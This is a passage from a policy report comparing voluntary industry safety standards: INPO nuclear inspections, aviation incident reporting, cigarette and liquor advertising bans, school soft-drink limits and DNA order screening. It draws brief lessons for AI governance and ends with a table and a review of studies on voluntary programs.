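The NRC checks whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO compares it with the industry's best practice. In 2010 there were 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the site's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks there. Roughly a third of the team worked permanently for INPO, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The inspectors avoided checklists, which might have encouraged plants to tick boxes, and watched how operators handled simulated emergencies.

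INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. It gave about 40% of sites a 1, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. Every November, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said that this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer."

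Unlike the early members of Responsible Care, utility executives learned from inspectors how their peers had performed, so they could put pressure on a company that did poorly. They also had a reason to help that company, and sometimes lent it staff.

INPO keeps the grades from the public so that plant workers will speak frankly to inspectors, but the plants' insurer sees them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by the utilities, covers damage to their plants and interruptions to their power production. It charges lower premiums for sites with better INPO ratings. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight. As of 2011 no utility had tried this, and the oil spill commission expected that NEIL would quickly consider withdrawing coverage from one that did.

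Insurance alone did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Trout notes that another insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, already covered plant operators' liability at the time. He suggests that a mutual such as NEIL may police its customers better than an insurer with outside shareholders, but he compares only two insurers, and NEIL could also rely on INPO's inspections.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can suspend a member that refuses to fix serious problems, after approaching the member's chief executive and, if necessary, its board. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility hasn't reported it, INPO must make sure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out. The NRC can then revoke the plant's license, which INPO cannot do. INPO describes its suspension and reporting rules in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the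 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

Utilities could recover much of the cost of following INPO's standard by avoiding shutdowns. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to just under $1 million per reactor. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, recently put the cost of recovering from a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Allowing for inflation, a utility would recover its dues if INPO prevented one such shutdown per reactor every seven to ten years. This estimate leaves out the cost of lending staff and making repairs.

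### Peach Bottom

In its early years, INPO had yet to show that it would act against a member. Its dispute with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, became the test. The best record of the dispute is a long letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote in January 1988. A Philadelphia Electric executive forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the company's two top executives. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, and INPO sent a team to check on progress. In late 1986 the grade improved to 4. The NRC had also been pressing the company, and the NRC's chairman met the chief executive too.

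On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The oil spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted this order, but Pate's letter gives a more direct cause. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional. The engineers told management what the operators were doing, then told the NRC when nothing improved. INPO had repeatedly criticized the operators' conduct and supervision, but the first mention of sleeping in Pate's chronology comes with the shutdown.

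The company now needed the NRC's approval to restart, which gave INPO more influence. At the company's request, INPO formed a panel of five industry advisers. Management blamed the operators and sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. In August Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September executives still told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant, and the NRC rejected that explanation. INPO inspected the plant again that month and returned it to the lowest grade.

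In December Pate insisted on seeing the company's internal investigation. Witnesses had described video games, paper-ball fights and one time when everyone in the control room was asleep. In his letter, Pate called the staff's behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." He also pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while apparently nobody at headquarters had faced consequences. He sent copies for every member of the board and asked the company to share the letter with NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials.

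Austin's covering letter said that management accepted "full responsibility." Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. Trout, citing Rees, says that INPO brought down a utility's two top executives by leaking information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If he means Peach Bottom, "leaking" is misleading, since Pate openly asked the company to hand over the letter. Later in 1988 the NRC (1988) answered a Pennsylvania official's questions about its decision to fine the company and some of its employees.

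Rees presents INPO as a surprising success of "communitarian" regulation, in which members of an industry hold one another to shared norms. The Peach Bottom case partly supports him, because INPO acted against a member with help from other utilities' executives. But more than two years of private warnings, including the lowest grade, failed to change how the company ran the plant. INPO's criticism became hard to ignore once the NRC had closed the plant and would decide when it reopened. The episode also strengthened INPO's later warnings, since other utilities had seen what could happen. By 2011 the lowest grade, a 5, led to a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

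### How much credit does INPO deserve?

The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. According to the oil spill commission, emergency shutdowns became much less frequent over the following three decades, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO reports that by the end of 2024 the typical plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. It also reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

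The oil spill commission credits INPO with these gains only "in part." Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant has always belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. The NRC also became stricter after the accident, operators gained experience, and utilities had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns with or without INPO.

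Plant closures can improve the average too. Suppose eight plants have one emergency shutdown a year and two bad ones have six each. The average is two, but it falls to one if the bad plants close, even though no remaining plant has become safer.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that used a model to try to isolate INPO's effect on American plants. The study found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but its results depend on assumptions about how the plants would have performed without INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO's grades are secret, so outsiders can't easily check these criticisms.

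INPO probably made plants safer, since its inspectors found real problems and executives had strong reasons to fix them, but nobody has established how much of the improvement in safety it caused.

### New companies and fewer federal inspections

INPO's coverage may now be weakening. Dozens of companies, many of them technology startups, hope to build new kinds of reactor. Nine were taking part in a federal pilot program in April 2026, and Camacho found only one of them in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Most are years from generating electricity, and several said they might join later. An adviser to one, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. An accident at a startup's reactor could damage the older companies, which have followed INPO's standards for decades.

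The existing utilities remain committed. INPO still holds its annual conference for chief executives, and the NRC's chair at the time joined it in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO has cut back its routine inspections at strong plants. It still sends teams of 18 to 25 people, but midway between those visits it may send a core team of only four, plus any specialists needed based on the plant's record.

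The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, on instructions from the White House. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and has called INPO's process "way more intrusive" than the NRC's own. But Trout cites an argument by Rees and Neil Gunningham that companies keep regulating themselves partly because they fear stricter government rules. If they are right, reducing federal inspections could weaken the self-regulation Nieh is relying on.

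### Protected reports in aviation

American aviation relies more on getting people to admit mistakes than on grading companies. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that lets pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report safety problems. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines later set up similar programs with their unions and the FAA, and they also share data from flight recorders.

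NASA receives these reports but has no power to punish, which makes it easier to trust. Protected reporting can also reveal problems that inspectors miss. At Peach Bottom, the General Electric engineers knew about conduct in the control room that INPO's visits had apparently not uncovered.

In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident data and agree on remedies. The team aimed to reduce the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% within ten years, and it estimates the risk fell by 83%. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) attributes much of aviation's progress to shared data and to companies' agreement not to compete on safety. The effect of data-sharing alone is hard to measure, because better aircraft and warning equipment also contributed, and some of these improvements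 came about because the team or the FAA pressed for them.

Having the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA already had records of thousands of close encounters between aircraft around the airport.

### Lessons for AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons for AI from each industry. They conclude that voluntary programs can be important in reducing the risks of frontier AI because they use the companies' own expertise and resources. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body founded by leading AI developers. Another two are for national regulators. The record at Peach Bottom supports giving regulators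 a role, as do later proposals for a self-regulatory body for AI under government supervision.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, thinks the Forum could be the start of an INPO for AI but has "a very long way to go." AI developers would also find it harder to copy INPO because they compete with one another. Most American utilities were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a company that lent its best engineers to a struggling plant did not lose customers to that plant's owner.

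Airlines share safety data even though they compete, and INPO says that utilities have kept doing so in places where they now compete. But companies in these programs rarely have to hold back a product while their rivals keep selling theirs. A well-run reactor usually produces more electricity, whereas an AI developer that delays a model gives its competitors time to catch up.

INPO's founders also understood the main hazards. Their engineers knew to keep the reactor core cool and its radioactive material contained, and the utilities used a few familiar designs. Inspectors could therefore recognize good practice and grade a plant against it. In AI, by contrast, Trout traces the science of testing models for dangerous abilities and controlling untrusted models back only to work published in 2024. An inspector could check whether an AI developer follows its own safety procedures, but would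 have much less basis for judging whether those procedures are good enough.

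## What happened when firms agreed to restrict advertising, school sales and DNA orders?

Several industries have agreed to give up a way of reaching customers or to turn away certain orders. Such limits are easier to check than how well a company runs a reactor, which takes a trained inspector to judge. Anyone with a television, for example, can see whether a distiller is advertising on it. American cigarette makers offered to restrict their advertising, and the offer became law. Distillers kept their agreement not to advertise on television for decades, then dropped it within months. Soft-drink companies largely kept their promise to limit sales in schools. Companies that make DNA to order have never persuaded all their competitors to check who is buying what.

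### Cigarette makers leave television and radio

In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, ordered stations that ran cigarette commercials to give "significant" airtime to messages against smoking, so companies that bought commercials were also helping to keep those messages on the air. By early 1969 cigarette sales had begun to slip, and the FCC voted 6 to 1 for a ban on all cigarette commercials, according to Time's *The Rising Battle over Cigarette Advertising*. It was unclear whether the FCC had the power to impose a ban, so Congress or the courts would probably have to decide.

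The industry's lobby group protested. But in July Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that all nine American manufacturers were willing to stop advertising on television and radio. Time's *Tobacco* reports that they offered to stop on December 31 if broadcasters agreed, and otherwise by September 1970, when their contracts ran out. The FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promised to drop their own plans for strict rules if the offer worked.

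Broadcasters earned about $225 million a year from cigarette commercials and had proposed phasing them out over three years, starting in January 1970. The cigarette companies offered to stop sooner. One likely reason is that the commercials cost the nine companies an average of $25 million a year each, and much of this advertising only moved smokers from one brand to another.

Suppose two cigarette companies each earn 100 before paying for commercials, which cost 20. If both advertise, their commercials cancel out and each keeps 80. If only one advertises, it takes 30 from its rival and ends up with 110, while the rival has 70. Each company earns more by advertising, whether or not its rival does, but a ban covering both would raise each one's profit from 80 to 100. If commercials also attract new smokers, the ban is worth less to the companies and could even cost them money.

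According to Mother Jones, Cullman also saw leaving television as a way to reduce competition for established companies, because a new company would find it too expensive to introduce a brand without commercials. In the bargain with Congress, the industry also got references to cancer and other diseases removed from the warning label, and its lawyers added a clause that later helped it fight liability suits in state courts.

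The manufacturers worried that if they made the agreement by themselves, broadcasters would sue them for collusion and claim triple damages, Time reports, so they asked for protection from antitrust law. AI developers might also want such protection before agreeing to slow down together. It can also be profitable. When the industry sought an antitrust exemption again in the 1990s, as part of a proposed legal settlement, FTC staff estimated that manufacturers would keep about two-thirds of any extra revenue from closer coordination as excess profit.

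Congress solved the problem with a law that took cigarette commercials off the air in January 1971. The companies moved much of their advertising to magazines, newspapers and billboards, but spent less in total that year than the year before. Anti-smoking messages became rarer too, because the FCC had required stations to run them only in answer to cigarette commercials. A federal appeals court confirmed that stations could still run the messages without giving the manufacturers time to reply.

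Cigarette sales rose again in the early 1970s, which suggests that the companies gave up much less than the headlines implied. The commercials may still have helped the industry, because the law cut the messages for and against smoking at the same time.

The threat of law was strong in this case, and Congress then passed a law with sanctions that covered every manufacturer, including any that might enter the market later. Verifying compliance took no effort. The companies had no profitable substitute for cigarettes but didn't need one, because they could still sell as many cigarettes as people would buy. Shared reputation probably played a part, since the health evidence concerned every brand, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the fear of regulation it caused.

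### Distillers stay off the air for sixty years

American distillers kept their advertising off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no federal law required it. The agreement began soon after the end of Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, a spokeswoman for the distillers' trade association said that companies had just got their licenses back, were politically vulnerable and offered the radio ban as a goodwill gesture. No documents from the time confirm her account, but it fits the idea of pre-emption.

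For a long time the agreement cost the distillers little. As long as they all stayed off the air, none could use commercials to take another's customers, and they saved the money they would have spent on airtime, as in the cigarette example. A distiller could not have cheated secretly, and it would have struggled to buy national airtime because the broadcast networks also kept to the agreement, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

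The trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States, had no comparable hold over its members. Its board hears complaints and urges companies to revise or withdraw advertisements that break the association's advertising code. Its *Semi Annual Code Report July 2005 December 2005* (2018) claims that members have complied with every one of the board's decisions "throughout the decades." However, that record covers only cases the board ruled on, and a leading member had openly broken the broadcasting ban nine years earlier.

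Beer and wine companies had never joined the agreement. Bourbon Plus' *Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned?* gives the industry's own later view that beer brands used television to win customers from spirits between the 1970s and the 1990s. By 1996, sales of spirits had been falling for about 15 years. Changing tastes may explain some of the decline, but the distillers could see their competitors advertising on television, which the distillers had given up.

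Seagram, one of the largest distillers, began testing the ban in the fall of 1995, when an advertising agency pitched a campaign for Absolut vodka to cable channels including CNN, according to the Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads*. Seagram ran a commercial for Crown Royal whiskey on cable in March 1996 and another on an NBC station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June. Seagram said it did so because the ban penalized spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1996).

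Politicians reacted quickly and achieved little. Representative Joseph Kennedy II proposed a legal ban in June, but his bill stalled. In October he asked the FCC to investigate, and its chairman called the commercials "a troubling new development." But the FCC licensed stations and did not regulate advertising directly. A recent Supreme Court decision had also encouraged the distillers to reconsider their own ban. The Minnesota Daily's *Liquor industry ends era responsible ads* reports that their trade association abolished it on November 7, about five months after the Texas commercial.

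The agreement had survived a smaller breach. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reports that Domecq Importers had advertised a brandy on Spanish-language television over the years, with much less controversy. Seagram was a far more serious competitor. Once it was on the air, the other distillers risked losing customers to it as well as to beer, so staying off television had become more expensive. Kennedy's failure had also shown them that a law was unlikely. The theory of pre-emption predicts that firms will drop a standard in these circumstances.

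Other distillers may have wanted to advertise for years and been waiting for someone else to take the blame. If so, Seagram's commercials mostly revealed how little support the agreement had left. Britain's voluntary ban on television advertising for spirits ended similarly in the 1990s, when one distiller planned a campaign for Bell's whisky, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

By April 1998, Seagram's commercials had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). The national networks held out longer, and when one decided to accept liquor advertising, two members of Congress accused it of profiteering.

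The distillers could verify compliance as easily in 1996 as in 1948, so verification can't explain why their agreement collapsed. But the threat of law had gone. The agreement had never covered beer and wine companies, which were free to take the sales the distillers gave up. The distillers also had no profitable substitute and no strong sanction once a large member decided to leave. Shared reputation perhaps mattered most just after Prohibition, when the public might have turned against the whole trade again.

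### Soft drinks leave American schools

In 2006 Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Cadbury Schweppes agreed to remove full-calorie soft drinks from American schools by the 2009–10 school year. They made the agreement with the Alliance for a Healthier Generation, a joint project of the American Heart Association and former president Bill Clinton's foundation. They also accepted smaller portions and calorie limits for other drinks, such as juice and sports drinks.

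The consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest and lawyers who had sued tobacco firms had been preparing a case against the companies over soft-drink sales in schools, and they dropped it after the agreement. A threatened lawsuit can work like threatened legislation, since a company may accept a moderate limit to avoid a judge or jury imposing something worse.

The first progress report, for 2006–07, showed a 41% fall in calories from the companies' shipments to schools, according to Prepared Foods. The final report, in March 2010, put the fall since 2004 at 88%, according to the American Beverage Association's *Beverage Industry Delivers On Commitment to Remove Regular Soft Drinks In Schools*. The report also found that 98.8% of schools and school districts were following the guidelines at the start of the 2009 school year (Beverage Industry, 2010). A study in the *American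 Journal of Public Health* put the fall at 90% by the end of that school year, according to Coca-Cola United's *Schools & Full Calorie Beverages* (2012). The association's *Empowering Parents and Removing Calories from Schools* now gives a figure of 94%, which it attributes to an independent evaluation.

The beverage industry paid for the evaluation, which relied on shipment data from the companies. A drop this large is still unlikely to be an accounting trick. But the comparison starts in 2004, two years before the agreement, and many schools were tightening their own rules during the same period, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

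The companies' sales also fell much less than the calories they shipped. Suppose a school replaces 100 cans of cola, with 150 calories each, with 60 bottles of water and 20 sports drinks with 60 calories each. The calories shipped fall by 92%, from 15,000 to 1,200, but the number of drinks falls by only 20%. If the water is as profitable as the cola, the company's profit falls much less than the calories do. Shipment figures also don't measure what children drank after school, when they could still buy soda at a shop.

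Unlike the distillers, the drinks companies eventually faced regulation. Writing for the USDA, the US agriculture department, the Alliance later said its voluntary school food standards had helped prepare the way for mandatory federal rules. The companies had already changed what they sold in schools by the time the rules came, so they had to change less to comply.

The agreement met most of the conditions. The companies faced a threat of legal action, shared a reputation problem over childhood obesity, and already sold profitable substitutes. Coverage was good because three companies dominated the market. Verification was moderate because an evaluator checked shipments, but the industry paid for the checks. The agreement had few sanctions, although lawyers could have revived their case if a company had broken its promise.

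### DNA makers screen their customers

DNA synthesis companies make genetic sequences to order for researchers, who use them to develop medicines, vaccines and crops. A criminal could try to order part of a dangerous virus. To prevent this, many companies screen orders by comparing each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it.

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company to order a short piece of the smallpox genome, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and had it delivered to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) suggests that DNA companies probably took the story as a warning that one scandal could damage the whole industry. That summer seven firms formed a consortium to prevent misuse and lobby for sensible regulation.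 They disliked a 2004 smallpox law whose broad wording might have covered the virus used in the vaccine. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

Competition then nearly weakened screening standards before most firms had adopted any. A group of German companies drafted a code that required human experts to examine suspicious matches, but the experts were expensive and the price of DNA was falling. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper, fully automated check against a fixed list of sequences. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war." Critics complained that the automated check would catch less than the methods many companies already used, and its backers withdrew it by September. In November both companies joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a common screening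 protocol. Members promise to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*.

#### Who screens, and what it costs

The consortium suggests that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity to make DNA. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) repeats this figure but notes that nobody knows what share of synthetic DNA companies actually screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, subtracts the 80% from the whole market and concludes that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. This estimate assumes that every member screens and no outsider does. The remaining fifth of the market matters more here than it did for school drinks, because someone with bad intentions needs only one willing supplier.

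Companies can compare sequences cheaply with free software, but checking customers costs more. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from a Washington think tank, cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a one-time customer the human check would add 7% to 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. Regular customers spread the cost over many orders.

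Even a small cost can deter a company from screening DNA orders if it gains nothing by doing so. No one is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, and without good records investigators would struggle to trace a misused sequence to its maker. A British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, but companies would pay for the checks while the public received most of the benefit. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reports that some companies skip screening to save money.

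Nearly all the manufacturers and scientists interviewed for *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) said the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty about what counts as good enough. Manufacturers can't tell whether they are spending more than their competitors, and scientists can't tell which orders a supplier will question. Hovde and her colleagues support a screening mandate themselves, but their finding would help explain why large manufacturers do too.

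#### Testing the screeners

The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee about a test in which his team, with the FBI's approval, ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. IFP says that experts hotly disputed the methods of one such study, published in 2025, but that several unpublished studies, made with industry and government involvement, also found screening inadequate. IFP's authors have a stake in the subject, because they took part in one of those studies and work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. But even if a strict test would have cleared half of the companies that shipped to Esvelt, 18 of the 38 would still have failed.

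Companies that screen DNA orders can't safely advertise it with a public label, as companies certified under ISO 14001 do, because a list of companies that screen also shows criminals which ones to avoid. IFP therefore wants outsiders to remain unsure who screens. This protects the public but weakens the commercial reward for joining, so IFP proposes requiring screening by law across whole countries. In its model, screening reduces the risk very little when few companies do it, and much more once coverage passes 50 to 60%.

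Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that technical progress is making screening less useful. They no longer think it is enough to check only gene-length sequences, and they think many current methods may need updating to cope with AI. A company that faithfully followed the 2009 protocol could therefore provide less protection each year.

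#### From a promise to a condition of funding

For years no country legally required DNA suppliers to screen orders. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal grants to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened, but it accepted the suppliers' own word that they did. The rule still had some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

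The Trump administration replaced this framework on November 5, 2026. Under the new policy, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools and the suppliers, including by posing as an attacker. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy also covers new benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

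The policy still doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's work also depends on its funding. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend mandatory screening to the wider market, but neither has become law. The House bill was introduced on August 31 and then went to committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

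The large manufacturers want such a law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that companies including Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills. A law would make competitors pay for screening, as the large companies already do, and would weigh most on small firms without their own screening staff. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could entrench large companies. Hovde and her colleagues think this unlikely, because screening tools are cheap and small firms mostly compete on specialized products. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

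The European Union is considering a screening mandate with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to pass in 2027. Britain has published voluntary guidance, and a New Zealand bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, although by IFP's count it has a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA. Some large Chinese companies, including BGI, belong to the consortium and say they screen.

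DNA companies adopted screening because they shared a reputation and wanted to influence future law. They had nothing profitable to sell in place of the orders they refused, but they refused so few that this hardly mattered. Members' main cost was the screening itself, which suppliers outside the agreement could avoid. Verification was also weak, as Esvelt's test suggests, and companies that screened badly faced no clear sanction. The 2026 policy adds verification and sanctions for federally funded research, but other customers can still buy from suppliers that don't screen.

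## Which conditions separate standards that held from those that failed?

The DNA makers' screening agreement has lasted since 2009, although Esvelt's test suggests that it stops few bad orders. Because a standard can last without doing much good, the table shows separately whether firms adopted each standard, whether they kept it, and whether it reduced the harm that prompted it. A condition counts as partial if it was weak or applied to only some of the firms.

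| Case | Threat of law | Shared reputation | Profitable substitute | Coverage | Verification | Sanctions | Adopted | Kept | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CFC makers, 1970s | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | No | – | – |
| CFC phase-out, from 1986 | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HFC phase-down | Partial | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Yes | Partly | Too early |
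| Responsible Care, before 2002 | Present | Present | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Yes | Yes | Not on pollution |
| Responsible Care, with compulsory audits | Partial | Unknown | Absent | Partial | Partial | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No measurable effect |
| INPO | Partial | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Cigarette commercials | Present | Partial | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Yes | Yes, by law | Hardly |
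| Spirits advertising | Faded | Faded | Absent | Partial | Present | Absent | Yes | Until 1996 | Unmeasured |
| School soft drinks | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| DNA screening, before the 2026 policy | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Yes | Yes | Weakly |

### What the lasting standards had in common

The CFC phase-out and the school drinks agreement reduced the harms they targeted, and INPO probably did too. All three covered nearly every firm that could have taken the business others gave up. Outsiders or rivals could check at least part of what each firm did, and a firm that broke the rules stood to lose something.

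Firms in these cases also recovered at least part of what restraint cost them. The chemical and drinks companies had other products to sell. The utilities had no new product, but they avoided costly shutdowns. "Profitable substitute" may therefore be too narrow a name for the third condition. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King describes tuna and lobster fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, who lowered their own catch limits and earned more. They had no substitute product either, but the lobsters they left in the sea kept breeding.

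Responsible Care and DNA screening have lasted with patchy coverage and few penalties, but neither costs its members many sales. The distillers' agreement, the only one in the table that collapsed, also cost its members few sales until they faced competition from beer and wine. Firms can apparently keep a standard going with little enforcement if it hardly reduces their sales, but a standard that costs them more sales seems to need nearly complete coverage.

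Shared reputation seems to mainly help standards get adopted. It was strong for INPO and the drinks companies, but it was just as strong for the chemical companies, which cut pollution no faster than other firms. It played little part in the CFC phase-out, the most effective of these standards.

The effect of the threat of law is harder to judge. Every standard that firms adopted followed at least some threat, but American CFC makers faced one in the 1970s and still did not support limits. The prospect of a substitute wasn't enough either. In 1986 European CFC makers could have developed the same substitutes as DuPont, but they faced a weaker threat from their own governments and resisted limits. The threat can also matter after adoption, since the distillers dropped their agreement once a law looked unlikely.

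Two cases don't fit the six conditions well. The law on cigarette commercials covered everyone and was easy to enforce, yet cigarette sales rose. Strong enforcement does little if the rule restricts the wrong thing. HFCs had substitutes and the American limits on them had the force of law, but the EPA still loosened some deadlines to help supermarkets. None of the six conditions covers customers' political influence.

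### Evidence from many programs at once

Researchers have also compared large numbers of voluntary programs, most of them environmental. These programs usually require less of firms than a phase-out does, but the samples are much bigger.

In *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Coglianese and Borck (2009) judge such programs mainly by how many firms join and how much the average member changes. An example from *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), a review by the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, shows why both matter. Half of an industry joins a scheme to cut pollution by 20%, but a fifth of the members do nothing. Members' pollution falls by 16% on average, and the industry's by only 8%.

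In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) reviewed research on voluntary environmental programs in the United States, Europe and developing countries. They found that the programs had not attracted a large share of polluting firms, and that any effects studies detected were generally small. Programs worked best when the government checked members' claims and mandatory rules were a real prospect. The review mainly covered programs that governments had designed or negotiated, so its conclusions apply less directly to codes that an industry writes for itself.

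Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine earlier studies of voluntary environmental programs, covering more than 30,000 firms, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008). Firms outside the programs improved their environmental performance 7.7% more than participants did, and 24% more than participants in programs where members monitored themselves. These gaps may partly be because larger and dirtier firms join more often. The results also overlap with the table, because Responsible Care was one of the programs.

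The RSPB did a broader review, searching the web for voluntary schemes in many sectors and finding enough information to score 161 of them. It considered whether each scheme met its targets, how ambitious the targets were and how many firms took part. Of the schemes with enough data on each measure, 64% did poorly on meeting targets, 78% on ambition and 57% on participation. Overall, 82% did poorly on at least one measure.

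The RSPB then picked out the schemes that faced a credible threat of regulation or ran alongside other policies, such as taxes. Of these, 34% scored medium or high on every measure assessed, compared with 8% of the rest. About two-thirds of the schemes with such backing still did poorly on at least one measure. The comparison is rough, partly because the 8% figure also covers schemes for which the RSPB lacked information about any threat. Fewer than a fifth of the 161 schemes had data on all three measures, so some could pass by doing well on just one. The RSPB sometimes relied on industries' own reports, and for most schemes it could not tell whether the scheme had caused the changes.

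A regulator who watches closely may have a different effect from one who makes threats. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Perhaps a firm that signs under a direct threat mainly wants to end the threat. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through, which fits the failure of INPO's private warnings at Peach Bottom. All these facilities were already subject to a binding law, so the study is better evidence about enforcing existing rules than about the fear of new ones.

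Voluntary environmental programs with more rigorous internal rules did more for members' environmental and financial performance, according to *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), which combined 103 studies of 23 programs. Because the rules vary by program, the comparison depends more on the 23 programs than on the 103 studies. Strict rules can also put firms off. *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Tashman, Flankova and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in which strictness affects how well a program works and how legitimate it looks, but also how much it costs to adopt.

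Stronger incentives have not usually produced deep cuts. In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer summarize research on seven programs in the United States, Europe and Japan. Among the energy and climate programs, those with the strongest incentives had the largest effects, but according to Resources (2007) the difference was small and every effect was below 10%. Morgenstern and Pizer conclude that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory programs. Calories from soft drinks shipped to schools fell far more, but the soft-drink companies had other drinks to sell.

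### Outside force, impartial checks and a way to change the rules

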